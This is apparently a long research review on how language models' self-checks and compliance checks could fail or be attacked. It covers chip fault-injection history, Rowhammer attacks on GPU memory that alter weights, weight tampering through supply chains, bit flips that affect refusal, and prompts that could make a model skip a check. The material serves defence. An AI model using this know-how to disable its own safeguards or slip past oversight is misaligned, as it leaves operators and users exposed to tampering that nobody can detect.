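### Outside doubt works better than self-monitoring

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion weights to rate their confidence after each step of a maths problem. An AI judge then located the first mistake in 2,017 flawed solutions. At that step, each model's average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence in the solution up to that point fell by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in one model, and at no more than 1.6% in the others. When Theron compared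 right and wrong steps at the same position in a solution, the ratings separated them little better than guessing, with scores of 0.50 to 0.56.

The models did respond to doubt that someone else inserted. After a wrong step, Theron changed the model's confidence rating to either 10% or 95% and let it continue. The models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often with the 10% rating than with the 95% rating. Replacing the models' own ratings with 95% lowered their success by less than 3 points, probably because they were already very confident.

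After a correct step, a low rating and an instruction to reconsider reduced one model's success from 76.2% to 53.4%. The models seem to have followed the warning without judging whether it was justified, so a warning from outside the model helps only if it is right often enough. Theron didn't test reasoning models, whose training contains many more corrections.

Reasoning models can fail in a related way when a whole line of thought is wrong. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested distilled models with 7 to 70 billion weights on maths, science and coding. When asked directly, the larger models almost always recognised that a passage of reasoning was about a different question. When the researchers placed the same kind of passage at the start of a model's own reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 92% of its original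 level.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-weight model's failures after short irrelevant passages. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the wrong subject. In 29, it stopped at least once to check its work, but it checked only the details of what it was doing and didn't notice that it was answering the wrong question.

Larger models were no better at recovering from these short passages, and the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. A prompt to think again, placed directly after the passage, helped most when the model had started from a wrong solution or from a full solution to a slightly different question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

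This seems to conflict with the high recovery rates that Phan and colleagues found, but those models had only one wrong sum, which a local check can repair. Yang and colleagues gave the models an entire false start, so they had to go back to the question to recover.

### Which tasks depend on self-checking

Losing self-checks matters least on short maths problems, because a capable model gets most of them right the first time and its checks often miss the mistakes it does make. Checks should matter more in long tasks, where one early error can spoil everything after it, and in tasks where the model can compare its work with something definite, such as the rules of Sudoku or the target number in a puzzle. They matter less where the model has to judge its answer with the same faulty knowledge that produced it.

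None of these studies measures tasks where a model acts on the world, such as editing files or sending payments. A model solving a maths problem can correct an error many steps later and still give the right answer. But an agent that deletes the wrong database may be unable to undo the mistake, so it has to catch it before it acts.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of rare but serious failures. If a check prevents a disaster in one task out of every 1,000, removing it would lower the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would notice that drop on a test of 500 problems, where chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two, but the harm could still outweigh everything the operator saved on tokens.

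An operator using Long and colleagues' selective method could remove such a check without any attacker. Whether the method interrupts a check depends on how often similar checks found an error, not on how serious the error would have been. This is sensible for routine algebra. But a final check before an irreversible action would also confirm the plan nearly every time, so the method would class it as unnecessary.

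Compliance checks have the same problem. Most requests are harmless, so the check nearly always allows them, and a model without the check could score just as well on tests of mathematics, science and coding.

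## What do fault attacks on chips teach about protecting a check?

A bank card has to check a PIN even when a thief is holding it. Chip designers have therefore worked for decades on keeping a check running in a device that an attacker can physically disturb. They have developed many ways to add a second check, but attackers have repeatedly defeated both checks with a single fault.

### From leaked keys to skipped PIN checks

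Fault attacks began in cryptography. In September 1996, three researchers at the American company Bellcore announced that an error in a smart card's calculation could expose its secret key, as Akkar, Goubin and Ly recount in *Automatic Integration of Counter-Measures Against Fault Injection Attacks*.

Giraud and Thiebeauld, in *A Survey on Fault Attacks*, explain how this works for RSA, a common method of signing messages. The card keeps two prime numbers, p and q, secret and publishes their product N. To save time, it calculates each signature in two halves, one using remainders after division by p and the other using remainders after division by q, and then combines them. Suppose a fault spoils only the half for q. The faulty signature s′ and the correct signature s still leave the same remainder when divided by p, so their difference is a multiple of p but not of q:

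gcd(s − s′, N) = p

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer can find almost instantly. Dividing N by p then gives q, which breaks the key.

One defence against this attack is a self-check, in which the card verifies each signature with its public key before sending it. Verification is usually fast, because public keys are often short. It also uses a different calculation from signing, so the same error is unlikely to occur in both.

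The attack was only a theory at first, but a few years later Sergei Skorobogatov and Ross Anderson used a photographic flash lamp to flip a bit in an old, unprotected chip. Attackers could then target anything a card's software did, including its checks. Akkar and colleagues give the example of skipping the PIN verification. Giraud and Thiebeauld write that even a very secure PIN check is pointless if an attacker can skip the instruction that calls it, because the program then continues as if the PIN had been correct.

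The same weakness exists in much larger chips. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues used brief changes in the supply voltage to defeat the boot security of an Nvidia chip found in Tesla's autopilot (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, 2021). *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes a similar attack that made AMD server processors accept software that should have failed a signature check.

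### What a fault can do

A fault model lists the errors a designer expects an attacker to be able to cause. The most important error for checks is a skipped instruction. Suppose a program compares the entered PIN with the stored one, jumps to "reject" if they differ and otherwise continues to "accept". If the processor skips the jump, the program accepts any PIN.

A fault can also corrupt a value, such as the stored PIN or the result of the comparison. Or it can change the order in which the program carries out its instructions (the control flow) and send the processor straight to "accept". The effect depends on what the processor is doing at the time. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) gives the example of one flipped bit, which might make one bit of the result wrong during an addition but can make the processor fetch a completely different number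 during a memory access.

Giraud and Thiebeauld distinguish permanent faults, which change stored data or code, from transient ones, which disturb a computation while it runs. The closest equivalents in a language model are changes to the weights and changes to the activations, respectively.

Yuce and colleagues also point out that the attacker doesn't have to be near the chip, since malicious software on the same machine can cause some faults. Rowhammer is the best-known example. Its use against GPU memory falls under attacks on models in service.

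### Repeating a computation

The simplest protection is to run the computation twice and release the result only if both runs agree. Giraud and Thiebeauld recommend this for encryption, assuming that an attacker can't cause the same fault twice. It doubles the running time, although repeating only the last few rounds of encryption adds less time.

The assumption soon became doubtful. Moro, Heydemann and colleagues (2014) noted in *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* that even cheap equipment could time faults accurately enough to hit both runs. Hitting two instructions only a few clock cycles apart was much harder, so they repeated each instruction immediately.

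Repeating instructions can protect a program when the processor skips one. Some instructions can appear twice unchanged, such as one that copies a number, because copying it to the same place again has no effect. Adding to a running total twice would give the wrong answer, so the protected program copies the total to a spare location twice, then calculates the new total from that copy twice. Moro and colleagues found replacements of this kind for nearly all of the 151 instructions in a widely used Arm instruction set. They used a model checker, a program that examines every state a small system can reach, to prove that the replacements give the right result even if the processor skips any one instruction.

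With the protection, three encryption and hashing programs took 114% to 186% longer to run, and their code roughly tripled in size. Protecting only the last two rounds of one encryption program reduced the extra time to 19%. Moro and colleagues did not claim full protection against fault attacks.

They then tested the method on a real chip with electromagnetic pulses, in *Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks* (Moro, Heydemann and colleagues, 2014). The basic version didn't seem to work. The chip fetched 32 bits of code at a time, so two short copies of an instruction arrived together and one pulse could corrupt both. When they used a longer form of each instruction, the copies arrived separately and the protection became very effective.

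They also tested another group's method, which loads a value twice and compares the copies. Its basic form gave a pulse more chances to succeed than a single unprotected instruction did.

A 2016 reply, Schaumont's *Software Fault Resistance is Futile*, summarises experiments that he carried out with Bilgiday Yuce and others. A processor works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage, so one well-placed glitch can corrupt the first copy of a value and also cancel the comparison that would have revealed the difference. The group defeated several published protections this way, including the one that Moro and colleagues had proved correct.

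The proof was correct, but it covered only a single skipped instruction, and the glitch affected more than one. A defender who relies on such a proof also has to show that real attackers can cause only the faults it covers.

### Duplicate circuits and error-detecting codes

Designers can also duplicate a circuit and have the chip compare the two results. This needs about twice the circuitry and misses any fault that affects both copies in the same way. Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, cite an attack that used two lasers to cause the same fault in both copies. They expect three lasers would defeat a majority vote among three copies. Each extra copy therefore makes an attack more expensive but not impossible.

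Error-detecting codes need less storage than a full copy of the data, because they add only a few bits calculated from it. A single parity bit, for example, is set so that the total number of ones is even. One flipped bit makes the total odd, which reveals the error, but two flipped bits leave it even and go undetected. Longer codes detect more patterns of errors but take more storage and checking time.

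Giraud and Thiebeauld suggest protecting a secret key with a code of this kind and checking it after each signature. This would detect a corrupted key, but it can't help if a fault makes the processor skip the check, because the code protects only the data, not the decision based on it.

Some recent encryption methods have fault protection built into their design. Breier and Hou describe one, called DEFAULT, that resists attacks which compare correct and faulty outputs. It fails against an attack that uses the runs in which a fault changed nothing, so there is no error to detect.

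### Checking the path through a program

Control-flow integrity means checking that a program has run its steps in a permitted order. In the system that Akkar and colleagues built, the developer marks points that a run must pass, and the card records each one as the run passes it. Before doing anything sensitive, the card compares this record with the permitted paths. If a run reaches "pay" without passing "PIN checked", its record doesn't match any permitted path, and the card can stop.

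The smart cards of the time had fewer than ten bytes of working memory to spare for protection, so the developer had to choose which steps to protect. Akkar and colleagues tested the strongest version of the protection by firing a laser at a card while it ran a simple calculation. The protection detected about 80% of the runs that gave a wrong result.

They offer two explanations for the other 20%. The laser may have changed a single operation without affecting the path, which this method isn't designed to detect. Or it may have caused an error and also disturbed the checkpoints, so that the protection failed too.

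Later designs moved this checking into hardware. Boulifa, Di Natale and Maistri (2025), in *Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks in Processors*, list versions that increase a chip's area by up to 55% or its running time by up to 63%, although many add much less. They compared ten designs and marked all of them as covering control-flow errors, but none as covering an inverted test, in which the processor takes the "accept" path when it should have taken "reject". Both paths are permitted, so a record of the path looks normal. This gap is serious for anyone protecting a check, because an inverted test silently lets a wrong answer through.

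### Sensors and failing closed

Sensors detect signs of an attack rather than errors in the result. Chips can carry detectors for unusual voltages, light, or a break in a wire mesh around the circuit. The designer has to anticipate the kind of disturbance and put the sensor close enough to detect it. Breier and Hou say attackers with more precise equipment can get past sensors.

A sensor is useful only if the chip acts on the alarm. A device fails closed if it rejects requests or shuts down when something seems wrong. However, false alarms then interrupt legitimate users, and an attacker who can't break in can still disable the device by setting off the alarm. Akkar and colleagues recognised that their system could raise an alarm when the result was correct, because a laser attack might disturb only the detection code.

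Failing closed also does little if the attacker can try again. In the AMD attack, a small controller reset the processor automatically after each failed attempt. Moro and colleagues restarted their chip before every pulse, and each attempt took about a second. At that rate, a fault that works once in a thousand tries would succeed after about 17 minutes on average. Shutting the chip down for good after several alarms would prevent this, but a run of false alarms could then permanently disable a customer's card.

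### The RP2350 challenge

A recent public contest tested many of these protections together on the RP2350, a chip released in August 2024 by Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers. CCC's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, the description of a conference talk, calls it one of the first generally available chips of its type with active protection against fault injection. The chip has glitch detectors that halt it and a coprocessor that double-checks critical steps during startup.

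Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the contest. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from a locked chip within a month. Nobody succeeded, so it extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. It then received four valid entries, and a team it had hired separately found a fifth attack. All five attacks required physical access to the chip.

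One entry used a specialised microscope to read the memory directly. The other four attacks used faults, and the table shows how each got past the protection it faced.

| Protection | Fault | Why the protection failed |
|---|---|---|
| The chip read a known "guard" value near its security settings to reveal power failures | Interrupted power to the memory | The memory kept returning the guard value, and the chip accepted it as its settings |
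| Hardened code examined each reboot command | One instruction skipped through a voltage glitch | A later function trusted the command without examining it again |
| The chip checked the signature on its software | One laser pulse | The chip checked different data, which had a valid signature, and then ran the unsigned software |
| The chip calculated each memory lock twice, compared the results and read the lock back | Two electromagnetic pulses | The two faults together left part of the memory unlocked |

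The signature check in the third row worked correctly, but on the wrong data. In the first row, the attacker exploited the value that was meant to reveal a fault.

Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Security through Transparency*, the research paper on the five attacks, that all of them succeeded despite the chip's dedicated protections, including its glitch detectors. The detectors measure only at particular places on the chip, as Muench and colleagues explain in their slides, so they can miss a pulse aimed elsewhere. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated how well its detectors worked, how hard it is to cause several faults reliably, and how much laser attacks cost.

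Raspberry Pi released a revised chip in July 2025. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the revision fixed the weaknesses behind all four fault attacks but did not stop attackers from reading the memory directly.

In November 2026, Plin defeated the revised chip with a laser (*Shoot on (Core)Sight*). The chip has a debugging mode that gives access to its internals. It stores eight copies of the setting that disables this mode, and the mode is disabled if at least three copies are set. However, a single unprotected register can override the setting while the chip is running, and Plin used the laser to change that register.

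Even with debugging enabled, the secret stayed locked after a normal start because the chip's software had applied a further lock. Plin bypassed that lock by using the chip's rescue mode, which stops the chip before the software runs, so the lock was never applied. Designers who rely on a system failing closed, for example by stopping, therefore have to check what remains accessible in that state.

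Plin tested one chip and had to open its package destructively to prepare it. He recommends extending redundancy along the whole chain, from the stored setting to the register that enforces it.

### Cost and skill

Plin's laser equipment cost about $250,000, but many fault attacks are far cheaper. Breier and Hou collected the lowest published costs for different chips and kinds of fault. Voltage attacks on the security features of Intel and AMD processors used a controller board costing about $30. A commercial device for producing electromagnetic pulses cost about $3,300. Breier and Hou put a typical laser setup at around $100,000, although one group had built a working one for under $500. Attacks with focused X-rays needed equipment worth millions.

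Skill is often a bigger obstacle than money. Breier and Hou say that the attacks with the $30 board required deep knowledge of the processors. Marius Muench, one of the RP2350 winners, said his attack took several months and involved many dead ends. But once someone has published a method, the next attacker can skip much of that work.

### Why two checks may be no better than one

Suppose a fault defeats a check with probability 0.1. If a second check fails independently with the same probability, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But if every fault that defeats the first check also defeats the second, the probability stays at 0.1 and the second check adds no protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats both a computation and its check, and the same can happen to two checks.

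Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let p be the chance that any one check fails, and c the chance of a fault that defeats all of them at once. With n checks, the chance that they all fail is roughly

c + (p − c)ⁿ

If p is 0.1 and c is 0.01, the probability that all the checks fail together is about 0.018 with two checks and about 0.011 with three. Adding more checks can't bring it below 0.01, so at that point the designer gains more by removing a shared weakness than by adding another check.

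These figures are for a single attempt. If each attempt has a 0.01 probability of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also choose which faults to cause, and may look first for a common cause that would almost never occur by accident. Failure rates from random errors can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

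### Where language models differ from chips

A language model's check is especially vulnerable to faults that also affect the reasoning it checks, because both normally use the same weights and context, and often the same activations. Asking a model to solve a problem twice, like repeating a computation on a chip, can catch a passing error that affects only one run. But altered weights are present in both runs and may produce the same mistake each time.

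Shared context can defeat a check even when nobody has tampered with the model. After an irrelevant opening passage, the models that Yang and colleagues tested often checked the details of the wrong problem. The RP2350's signature check failed in much the same way, since both checks worked correctly but on material that an attacker or experimenter had substituted.

But a model has no single instruction for rejecting a wrong answer. The three attention heads in Lee and colleagues' puzzle model come closest. Their larger general model mostly recovered on a later pass even with hundreds of heads disabled, whereas a program that has skipped its PIN check normally never goes back to it.

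Spreading a check over many components doesn't make them independent, however. Phan and colleagues weakened error-finding in that same model by adding a single vector. In chip designers' terms, tests that remove heads and tests that add a vector use different fault models, so passing one is little evidence that the model would pass the other. Moro and colleagues' proof failed in practice for a similar reason.

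Models also lack a built-in error signal that processors have. When Moro and colleagues corrupted an instruction, the result was usually invalid, and the chip reported an error. A layer in a language model will process almost any vector of numbers it receives, so moderate interference may not cause an error.

Comparing two results is also harder with a model. Two runs of an encryption program on the same input must match bit for bit, but a model can give two correct answers in different words, so the comparison has to judge whether they mean the same thing. If the same model makes that judgement, the comparison has the same weakness as the answers. Two answers may also agree because both are wrong.

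The probabilities in the previous calculation also fit accidental or imprecise faults better than deliberate editing. Someone attacking a chip may need thousands of attempts to hit the right moment, but someone with full access to a model's weights can make an exact change, test it and keep it. Extra checks inside the model therefore don't multiply the difficulty as they do on a chip.

It may be better to check the work by a different method, as the self-check for RSA signatures does. An ordinary calculator would have caught the wrong subtraction that Lee and colleagues' puzzle model accepted. The calculator shares no weights or activations with the model, so tampering with the model can't change the calculator's arithmetic. But if the model supplies the numbers, a fault can still make it send the wrong ones, and the calculator's answer will then be correct for those numbers but not for the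 original problem.

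## How could the weights of a model in service be altered?

An attacker could alter the weights of a model in service in four main ways: by using write access to the operator's systems, by altering a model file before the operator installs it, by taking over the software that serves the model, or by causing faults in the memory that holds the weights. Researchers have demonstrated memory faults on graphics cards in some detail since 2025. The other three don't depend on finding a weak spot in a chip, and give the attacker much more control over the change.

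### Write access, altered files and serving software

An employee or intruder with write access can edit the weights or replace them with a retrained version, and can test the result on a private copy first. A large provider runs many copies of a model, which its servers load from a stored file. A change to that file affects every copy loaded from it and survives a restart. If the attacker instead changes the weights in one server's memory, the change affects only the requests that server handles and is lost when the server reloads the weights.

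An attacker can get the same precision without entering the operator's systems by altering the model's file in the supply chain, between the developer and the operator, and waiting for somebody to install it. Casper and colleagues described this risk for open-weight models that pass through many hands. An operator who downloads the developer's own file can compare it with a fingerprint that the developer publishes. But many open-weight models circulate in versions that other people have compressed or trained further. These versions are supposed to differ from the original, so a mismatch doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with them.

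Serving software loads the weights and passes users' requests to the model. Anyone who controls this software can change the weights after loading, without altering the stored file, or change the activations instead. Such software has security flaws. *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)*, published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security in August 2026, listed vulnerable versions of Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's software for running models, and encouraged users to install the updates. The advisory isn't evidence that anyone has used those flaws to alter a model, and not every flaw would allow it.

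Altering the code around a model can do as much damage as altering its weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) altered a mathematical library that models use when they run on a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the computation for large models. This reduced the accuracy of the models they tested from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were still correct, so checking them alone would have found nothing wrong. The change was made through a memory fault, but an operator faces the same problem after any intrusion that reaches the code.

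### From eight flipped bits to hundreds of thousands

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row makes charge leak from the rows beside it. If enough charge leaks before the memory's next routine refresh, a bit flips. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. Manufacturers have added defences that refresh the neighbours of heavily used rows, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around them.

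Researchers had studied the effect in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before anyone showed it on a separate graphics card. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. They flipped eight bits in total across four of the memory's independent sections, or banks. A single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%.

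That attack required error-correcting memory (ECC) to be off. The attacker also had to run a program on the same card as the victim, with data from both in the same memory bank. An attacker can get this access when a cloud service lets customers take turns on one card. Someone who can only send prompts to a model doesn't have this access.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-centre products from seven families. The advice was good at the time because ECC stopped the attack.

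Three more attacks on the same card followed in 2026: GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer. All still produced fewer than a thousand flips per gigabyte. In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported far higher rates on four workstation cards. The table gives the paper's comparison, which scales up the results from the banks tested. ECC was off in every GPUThor test shown here.

| Attack | Card | Flipped bits per gigabyte |
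|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

Blacksmith, a leading attack on ordinary computer memory, reached about 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte, so graphics memory no longer looks much safer. The A5000 graphics card had about five times as many flips per gigabyte as the A4000, so it is risky to judge one card by a test of another.

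### Why error correction stopped being enough

The ECC on these cards appears to add one byte of check data to every 16 bytes. It can correct one wrong bit per block and detect two. Three wrong bits can look exactly like a single error elsewhere in the block, in which case the memory flips a bit that was right and passes on the corrupted data as if it were sound.

Multiple errors in a block become much more common as the total number of flips rises. If n flips land at random among m blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

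n² / 2m

GPUHammer's eight flips fell among about 34 million blocks, so the chance of two in the same block was around one in a million. On the A5000, GPUThor caused about 94,000 flips among 17 million blocks. The formula gives about 265 double flips, and Lin and colleagues found 306. The larger number of flips could therefore make ECC a weak defence in 2026, although the same ECC had been an excellent one in 2025.

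Tests across all four cards found 387 double flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and 2 triple flips, which it can miss altogether. Both triple flips were on the A5000. ECC was off in these tests, so the counts show the errors it would have had to handle.

The researchers also attacked one card with ECC on, the A6000, which they owned. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore wrongly reports a successful attack with ECC on for all four cards.

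On the A6000, ECC detected most of the errors it couldn't correct. When the card detects a double error, it stops every program running on it and needs a reset, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. Lin and colleagues report an average of one such error an hour in their introduction. A day's test on a single bank produced 11, or about one every two hours, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). For the A5000, the researchers estimate one every 20 minutes. An attacker can trigger these errors repeatedly to put the card out of action, as with a smart card's alarm.

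The same day's test produced one silent error, which ECC miscorrected. Lin and colleagues used it to gain full control of the host computer. They also found that when the card detects an error, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the affected program, which can still use the corrupted data during that time. Of 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this kind of attack. Finding a suitable error took about four days, and the main part of the attack then took less than two minutes.

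For a model in service, an attacker's control of the machine is more serious than a few wrong bits in the weights. Random flips occur wherever the memory is weak, but an attacker with full control can read or replace anything the machine holds, just like an intruder with write access. In the GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues also copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. A provider that relies on keeping its weights secret could lose that protection in the same attack.

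### Which cards and customers are exposed

The largest models generally run on data-centre cards with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which the memory chips sit in stacks beside the processor. No published Rowhammer attack appears to have succeeded on one of these cards. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100, which uses HBM2e. The later GPUThor attack caused none on an A30, which uses the older HBM2, or on several cards with other types of graphics memory, including the A10, L4 and L40.

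These results are reassuring but limited. The A100 was tested against the much weaker attack of 2025. The A30 was tested against the stronger one, but the researchers had developed that attack by studying GDDR6 and tested only one gigabyte of the A30's memory. They say the lack of bit flips might mean either that the memory isn't vulnerable or that getting past its defences requires a more sophisticated attack.

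Rowhammer can flip bits in HBM under laboratory conditions. Olgun and Osseiran (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, tested six HBM2 chips on programmable circuit boards that gave them direct control of the memory. Some chips were much more vulnerable than others, and one modern chip had an undocumented defence. An attacker on a data-centre card would have to work through the card's own processor and software, so the experiment shows a physical weakness but does not demonstrate a practical attack.

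The Next Web also repeats a warning that the attack on the host computer could work on the A100, on the grounds that the A100's ECC has the same limit and a triple error could get through there too. The reasoning about ECC is probably right, but an attacker would first have to cause a triple error on an A100, and the published tests haven't produced even one flip. Newer memory types, HBM3 and GDDR7, have additional error correction inside the memory chips. Lin and colleagues expect multiple flips to defeat this as well, citing attacks on ordinary memory, but they haven't demonstrated it on a GPU.

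How customers share a card matters as much as its memory. For GPUThor, the attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the GPU, without special privileges. The attacker could be another customer taking turns on the same card, or someone whose untrusted program runs on a machine with only one customer. GPUBreach also covers containers, which package programs so that several customers can use one machine. It excludes cards that the operator has divided into virtual GPUs, because operators mainly do this with HBM cards.

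A company that runs its own model on its own data-centre GPUs, and lets customers send only text, is therefore much less exposed than a small firm renting time on a shared workstation GPU. But a provider can let in outside code even if it shares its hardware with no other company. The Next Web's examples are a package that a training script downloads and an AI agent that runs programs in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate them from the rest of the system. Either could put a model at risk if the code gets access to a GPU that also serves the model.

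Some customers don't even have ECC, the protection that worked in 2025. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues report that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Turning it on can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory, so an operator who worries more about lost speed and memory than about Rowhammer has a reason to leave it off.

### What NVIDIA now recommends

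In August 2026, NVIDIA expanded its advice beyond turning on ECC, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research. NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with isolation that restricts which parts of the host computer's memory the card can access. It also tells operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how customers share cards. For settings that need more assurance, it recommends data-centre products. OSG adds that ECC alone isn't complete protection, and that a new software driver can't fully fix a hardware fault.

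NVIDIA says the isolation can "block or substantially limit" the route from the card to the host computer. The experiments support "substantially limit" more than "block". In the GPUThor tests, attacks that used detected errors reached the host only when the isolation was off, but the attack that used the silent error succeeded with it on. Silent errors were much rarer, at one in the day's test against 11 detected ones, so the isolation still makes an attack harder.

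Monitoring has gaps too. A sudden rise in corrected errors could warn an operator that somebody is hammering the memory, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing. The card's system for retiring damaged rows responds only to detected errors, not silent ones. An operator can therefore see many corrected errors and still have no record of a silent error that altered the weights.

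### Random faults and chosen faults

Flipping a single bit can change a weight slightly or enormously. In a common 16-bit format, one flip turns a weight of 0.5 into about 0.5005, while another turns it into 32,768. The average effect of random flips is therefore a poor guide to the effect of flips chosen by an attacker.

Huang and colleagues simulated accidental faults, with one random bit flip in each run. They report that accuracy, averaged over three models, fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks where the model writes a longer answer. The first figure came from faults in activations, and the second from faults in weights during a coding test. The largest fall for any single model was 5.3 points.

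Faults in weights probably did more harm in the longer tasks because they last for the whole response, while the damage from a corrupted activation often ends if the next token is still correct. The rest of the network can also damp a numerical error before it reaches the output. This damping is a by-product of the arithmetic and involves no self-checking.

On the two maths tests, where the models wrote out their reasoning, the average loss never exceeded 2.2 points. Self-checking is not a good explanation for this, because the three models date from 2023 and 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so they had little training in going back over their work.

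In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of three distilled reasoning models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and gave them problems from the 2024 AIME. They varied the error rate from one bit in a trillion to one in ten thousand. A rate of one in 100 billion would flip about one bit in an 8-billion-weight model that uses 16-bit numbers.

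At the lowest error rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but illogical, with wrong derivations, contradictions or loops. As the rate rose, the models began to mix languages or stop early, and eventually they wrote nonsense. The change was more abrupt in a separate test of coding models, where all the corrupted outputs were nonsense above a rate of one in a billion.

The fluent failures are worrying because they come from models that normally check their work. A small number of faults left the language intact while the reasoning went wrong, and the model's checks didn't correct the answer. But Wen and colleagues classified the finished answers and did not examine the checks separately, so a fault might have disabled a check or caused an error that a working check would have missed anyway. Their category also includes loops, which are easy to notice.

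Published work reports that flipping very few chosen bits can have large effects, including on whether a language model refuses harmful requests. But when Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) simulated selected flips one at a time in three language models, in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, the effects ranged from almost none to the loss of more than half the model's accuracy. Some flips made a model give the same answer to most questions, which might reveal the attack.

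Wang, Larson and colleagues did not try to cause the flips in real memory, where an attacker can flip only physically weak cells and the chosen bit must be stored in one of them. Simulations that allow any bit to flip therefore overstate what Rowhammer can do directly. They better represent what an attacker with write access could do, although that attacker would not need to limit the change to a few bits.

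### Has anyone aimed a memory fault at self-checking?

No published memory-fault attack appears to have targeted a model's checks on its own answers or its own state. *TFL* (2026), a paper on bit-flip attacks, describes earlier attacks on language models as mostly degrading general performance without controlling specific outputs. This offers a partial explanation, because someone who wants to ruin a model's accuracy has no particular reason to single out its checks.

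The work on refusal comes closest to studying attacks on self-checking, because a refusal normally depends on some kind of compliance check. However, it measures whether the model still refuses, not whether the check still works. A model that recognises that a request breaks its rules and complies anyway would produce the same result as one that fails to recognise the problem.

This gap in the literature is only weak evidence that such an attack would be difficult. Researchers may not have tried it, or they may have damaged checks without noticing, since a test of final accuracy doesn't record whether the model caught its own mistakes along the way. There is also no good evidence that the attack would be easy. Lee and colleagues saw their larger model recover when heads were disabled, which suggests it would not be, although disabling heads is a different kind of fault from changing a weight.

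An operator who finds a memory error should therefore be careful about relying on a quick accuracy test, especially one made up of short problems. Reloading the weights from a trusted copy removes doubt about the weights, but if the attacker gained control of the machine, the serving software and its libraries also need replacing.

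## Can a prompt do what direct access to activations does?

A prompt almost certainly can't put a model into exactly the internal state that steering produces, but it can often produce much the same behaviour. A user who can only send text to a provider-run model doesn't need to reproduce a steered state if a prompt can produce another state that also makes the model skip a check.

### Why a steered state matches no prompt

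Mishra and colleagues asked whether any prompt could produce the same activations as steering. They argued that a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, each of which produces one activation at a given layer and position. The space of possible activations is continuous, so prompts can reach only isolated points in it. Steering adds a vector to one of these points. If the vector is random, the chance of landing exactly on another reachable point is zero.

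Real steering vectors aren't random. Researchers usually calculate them from the model's own activations, so the vector and the reachable points depend on the same weights and might line up. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues take any two different prompts and measure the squared distance between the steered state of one and the ordinary state of the other:

g(Θ) = ‖ordinary state − steered state‖²

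Here Θ stands for all the model's weights. The proof assumes that the network is built from real-analytic functions, which are very smooth, so g is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. So one choice of weights with g above zero is enough to show that almost no weights give an exact match. Mishra and colleagues construct such a choice for each way the two prompts can differ. They rely on earlier work to extend the result from random starting weights to trained models.

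The proof also assumes that the prompts behind the steering vector vary in length and wording. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the two runs would almost surely diverge at the next.

The proof doesn't account for computers rounding their numbers. With 16-bit numbers, a residual stream 3,072 numbers wide has 2^49,152 possible values at one position. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than values once prompts are about 2,900 tokens long, so some long prompts must share a state. The counting argument therefore no longer works as it stands, although this doesn't mean that a prompt can reach any particular steered state. However, Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

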